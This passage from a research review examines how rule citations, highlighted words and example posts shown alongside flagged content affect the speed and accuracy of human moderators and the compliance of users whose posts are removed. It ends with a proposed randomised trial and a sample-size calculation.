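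The standard error of 0.32 seconds may be too small. The statistical model lets moderators differ in their normal speed but assumes that the marks help everyone equally, which the table suggests is false. Because the study included only 25 people, the saving for another team could be noticeably larger or smaller.

Neither explanation changed accuracy significantly. Overall accuracy is a weak test, because clicking "violation" every time would have scored 90%. With the post alone, moderators scored between 73% and 92%. The violations with wrong explanations are also a weak test, because a moderator who believed the explanation would still have made the right decision. The harmless posts are a better test, and the invented explanations did not significantly lower accuracy on them, over about 2,000 judgements in each display.

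A display that names only a rule is closest to the second condition, so a platform shouldn't expect it to save experienced moderators any time. The 95% confidence interval allows a saving of at most about 0.6 seconds. This makes sense, since people who apply a policy all day don't need to read it again, though they may not see at once which words in the post are supposed to break it.

Keyword rules make this easy to fix, because the software already identifies which words matched. The marks in the study also showed each word's role, which a plain highlight does not. A rule writer could add the roles once per rule, labelling "women" as the target and "hate" or "loathe" as the contempt. But if no rule matches a flagged post, the software has no words to mark.

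The study leaves several questions open. It did not include exemplars. At four words a second, reading "I loathe women at work, nothing gets done" takes two seconds, which is more time than the marks saved. New moderators might benefit more from seeing the rule because they are still learning the policy. The findings may not apply to people whose posts a platform removes, because their task is different. A real system may also give wrong explanations far more often than the one in the study, which could mislead moderators or lead them to ignore the display.

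### Do examples help?

Das and colleagues tested examples as explanations for non-experts. They gave US crowdworkers definitions of four propaganda techniques, then collected 540 responses about 20 news sentences. ProtoTEx, which classifies text by comparing it with learned prototypes, had misclassified half of the sentences, and the participants knew it was wrong half the time.

Without help, participants correctly judged whether a sentence contained propaganda 59% of the time. When they also saw five random training sentences, their accuracy fell to 44%. Irrelevant examples seem to be worse than none, which is a concern for any system that picks exemplars at random.

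The effect of ProtoTEx's examples depended on whether the classifier was right. Das and colleagues simulated classifiers of different accuracy by choosing which responses to count. When the classifier was always wrong, participants scored 38% with the examples alone and 26% with the examples and the prediction. When it was right half the time, participants shown the examples still scored below the 59% that people scored unaided. With the examples and the prediction, they scored 67% when the classifier was right three quarters of the time and 84% when it was always right.

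The real ProtoTEx is right about 79% of the time, judging from its F1 scores, so the 67% is the most relevant of these results. It is higher than the score of unaided participants, but anyone who simply copied a classifier with 75% accuracy would have scored 75%. The experiment also had no group that saw the prediction without examples, so the prediction may account for much of the gain. The sentences that the classifier gets right may also be easier for people.

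ProtoTEx's examples helped participants predict the classifier's decisions only slightly. Participants guessed correctly 50% of the time with these examples and 43.3% of the time with random ones, while blind guessing would give 40%. The 50% and 43.3% figures would fit groups of 60 responses, in which case the gap is only four answers. The examples did make people more willing to guess, since the share who had no idea fell from 23.3% to 8%.

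Which examples people see may matter as much as whether they see any. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (Ford and Keane, 2025) studied this with images of handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script. The 98 participants did not know the script. They judged 36 classifications, half of them wrong, and saw three training images from the predicted class with each one. One group saw the nearest neighbours. The other saw images that matched a typical member of the class in the regions that mattered most to the classifier. If the classifier mistook a "4" for a "5", the second group would see three typical fives, which would make the mistake easier to spot.

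| | Nearest neighbours | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rated correctness of wrong classifications (1 to 5) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Rated correctness of right classifications (1 to 5) | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Right judgements | 65% | 70% |
| Wrong judgements | 21% | 17% |
| Time per item | 15.68 s | 12.93 s |

People found more errors and worked about 18% faster with typical examples. However, they did not rate the explanations as more helpful, trust the system more or feel more satisfied, so a platform that only collected opinions would have missed the improvement.

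For text, this only indirectly supports choosing a typical exemplar for each rule instead of the one closest to the post. People can compare the shapes of four digits at a glance, but they have to read four posts, and they already understand the language. Both groups saw examples, so the experiment doesn't show that examples are better than no examples.

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations on a text task, classifying biographies, and on predicting incomes. The 26 participants thought aloud while they worked. Scores for individual features, such as words, increased their reliance on wrong predictions. Showing two similar training examples, each with its true label and the model's prediction, reduced it, and people then did better than either they or the model did alone. Readers have reason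 to be careful when the model got a similar example wrong, so a platform could show the classifier's decision next to each example's label. However, the sample was small and unusual, since 42% considered themselves experts in machine learning, and thinking aloud may have made participants more careful.

### When the explanation is wrong

Fluent explanations can persuade people of the wrong answer. Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, had GPT-3 argue both that a tweet was hateful and that it was not, for each of 100 tweets from HateXplain. They recruited 2,400 people to rate the tweets from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful). These are the average ratings with the shorter style of explanation:

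| Explanation shown | Harmless tweets | Hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Argues "hateful" | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Argues "not hateful" | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Both, side by side | 3.14 | 3.97 |

A wrong argument moved the average by 0.4 to 0.5 points, and showing both arguments cancelled the effect. Wang and colleagues also report that the explanations led people to misclassify about 20% of tweets. That figure is probably too high. They compared the majority vote of three people who saw an explanation with that of three others who did not, and the original annotators had disagreed on half of the tweets, so some of the votes would have differed by chance.

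One drawback of showing both sides is length. The longer version of the paired arguments averaged 173 words, and 69 of the 300 people who received it did not scroll to the end.

The professionals at Snapchat were less swayed by invented explanations than these crowdworkers were. Their experience may have protected them, but marked words are also less persuasive than a paragraph of prose.

Citing the wrong rule can mislead people too. In an experiment in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026), people in Germany reported illegal posts and chose the provision of German criminal law that each post violated. One group of 150 saw a single suggested provision with a short rationale, and another 150 saw arguments for and against several provisions. Each person received correct help with one illegal post and a planted error with another.

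| Help | One suggested provision | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 86.7% chose the right provision | 82.0% |
| Wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time with correct help | 204 s | 236 s |

The most damaging errors were close to correct, such as citing incitement to crime for a post that incites hatred. Moderation rules often overlap in the same way.

If the system cites the right provision in a share *a* of cases, these figures imply that the two displays do equally well when 86.7*a* + 46(1 − *a*) = 82*a* + 74(1 − *a*). This gives *a* ≈ 0.86, so a single citation is better only if it is right more than about 86% of the time. This is a rough estimate because the 4.7-point difference when the help is correct could be due to chance. Still, it suggests showing a single rule when the system is very reliable, and showing the competing rules with arguments for each when the fired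 rule and the nearest exemplar disagree.

A more persuasive style doesn't help. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to use tables of facts to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a set amount. When the AI's prediction came with a neutrally worded explanation, people followed the prediction more often, but their accuracy didn't change because they also followed wrong predictions more often. The most persuasive explanations made people much slower.

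One precaution is to keep the verdict out of the explanation. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for people who judge whether a text is AI-generated, on the grounds that a stated verdict anchors their judgement. A rule that proposes "flag" reveals the verdict, but the platform could hide the rule until the moderator has made a first judgement. Moderators may dislike this, since Chen and colleagues report that earlier research found that making people think harder improved their use of explanations but made the experience worse.

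### People whose posts are removed

A moderator's speed and accuracy are weak evidence of whether an explanation helps the author of a removed post. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) cites earlier findings that users are more likely to consider a removal fair if they know the guidelines or receive a reason for it.

*Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, looks at behaviour instead. It followed what Reddit users did after 11.8 million explanations of why posts were removed, from 2021 to 2025. It estimated the probability that each user complied, meaning that they neither posted much less nor kept having posts removed. This probability averaged 0.88 after formatting violations and 0.77 after harmful or illegal content.

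Longer messages were associated with more repeat removals, almost five times as strongly for harmful content as for problems with the user's account. Messages that gave causal reasons were associated with fewer. A short notice with one rule, the matched words and one exemplar would be consistent with both findings. Users also complied more after messages from bots than from human moderators, so an automated notice doesn't necessarily discourage compliance.

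None of this shows that the wording caused the behaviour. Moderators may write longer messages to people who have already caused trouble, and bots handle more of the routine cases. Every user in the study also received some explanation, so the results can't show whether citing a rule is better than citing none.

### A trial of rules with exemplars

No study described here tests a rule and its exemplar together, so a platform that wants to use them should run its own trial, starting with a small pilot to see whether there is room for improvement. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed two earlier experiments and found that explanations could add almost nothing to what people already knew when judging the sentiment of reviews, but did help them detect deceptive texts. If moderators already overturn 95% of wrong flags without help, exemplars can hardly improve on that.

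The main trial could randomly assign new moderators to three groups:

| Group | Shown beside each flagged post |
|---|---|
| Flag only | nothing else |
| Rule | the rule, with the matched words marked and their roles named |
| Rule and exemplar | the same, plus the rule's exemplar |

The first group is needed to separate the effect of the explanation from that of the flag. A fourth group could see an allowed post next to the exemplar, to test whether showing both keeps wrong flags from misleading people.

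Each participant judges 100 flagged posts. Seventy are violations with the right rule and exemplar, and 10 are violations with a wrong but plausible rule. The other 20 are harmless posts on which a rule fired, such as "I hate how often women get interrupted in meetings". Real false alarms are better than invented ones because they contain the mistakes the system makes. Participants should know that some flags are wrong, but not how many.

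Several experts should label the posts independently beforehand. Even researchers agree only weakly on which policy citation fits a difficult post, so the platform should report results for the disputed posts separately.

The main outcome should be the share of the 20 harmless posts that people clear. The others are:

- the share of the 80 violations that they confirm
- seconds per post, leaving out the first 20 posts while people get used to the display
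- how often they name the right rule for the ten posts with a wrong one
- how often they predict the classifier's decision on a few new posts afterwards
- which display they prefer, after they have seen all three.

For the sample size, suppose people who see only the rule clear 46% of the harmless posts, the success rate with a wrong citation in the experiment by Sekwenz and colleagues, and that the platform wants to detect a rise to 56% with the exemplar. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the number of judgements per group is

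n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.46 × 0.54 + 0.56 × 0.44) / 0.10² ≈ 388

This assumes that all judgements are independent, but one person's 20 judgements are not, because some people clear more posts than others. The usual correction multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgements per person and ρ is the correlation between them. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so each group needs about 1,125 judgements, or 57 people. Recruiting 60 per group, 180 in all, leaves a small margin for dropouts. Estimates from the pilot should replace the 46% and the 0.1, which are guesses for this task.

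Showing each person more posts would not greatly reduce the number of participants needed. With 80 harmless posts each instead of 20, a group would still need 44 people. A platform with only a few dozen experienced moderators should therefore have each of them use all three displays in varying order, as was done at Snapchat, so that it can compare each moderator's performance across the displays.

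Explanations for authors need a separate trial. When the platform removes a post, it could randomly send the author either the rule alone or the rule with its exemplar. It could then count how many authors appeal, how many of those appeals succeed, and how many authors break the same rule again within a month. Fewer appeals would be ambiguous on their own, since authors may have understood the decision or given up. To distinguish the two, reviewers could check a random sample of unappealed removals from each group and count the wrong ones.
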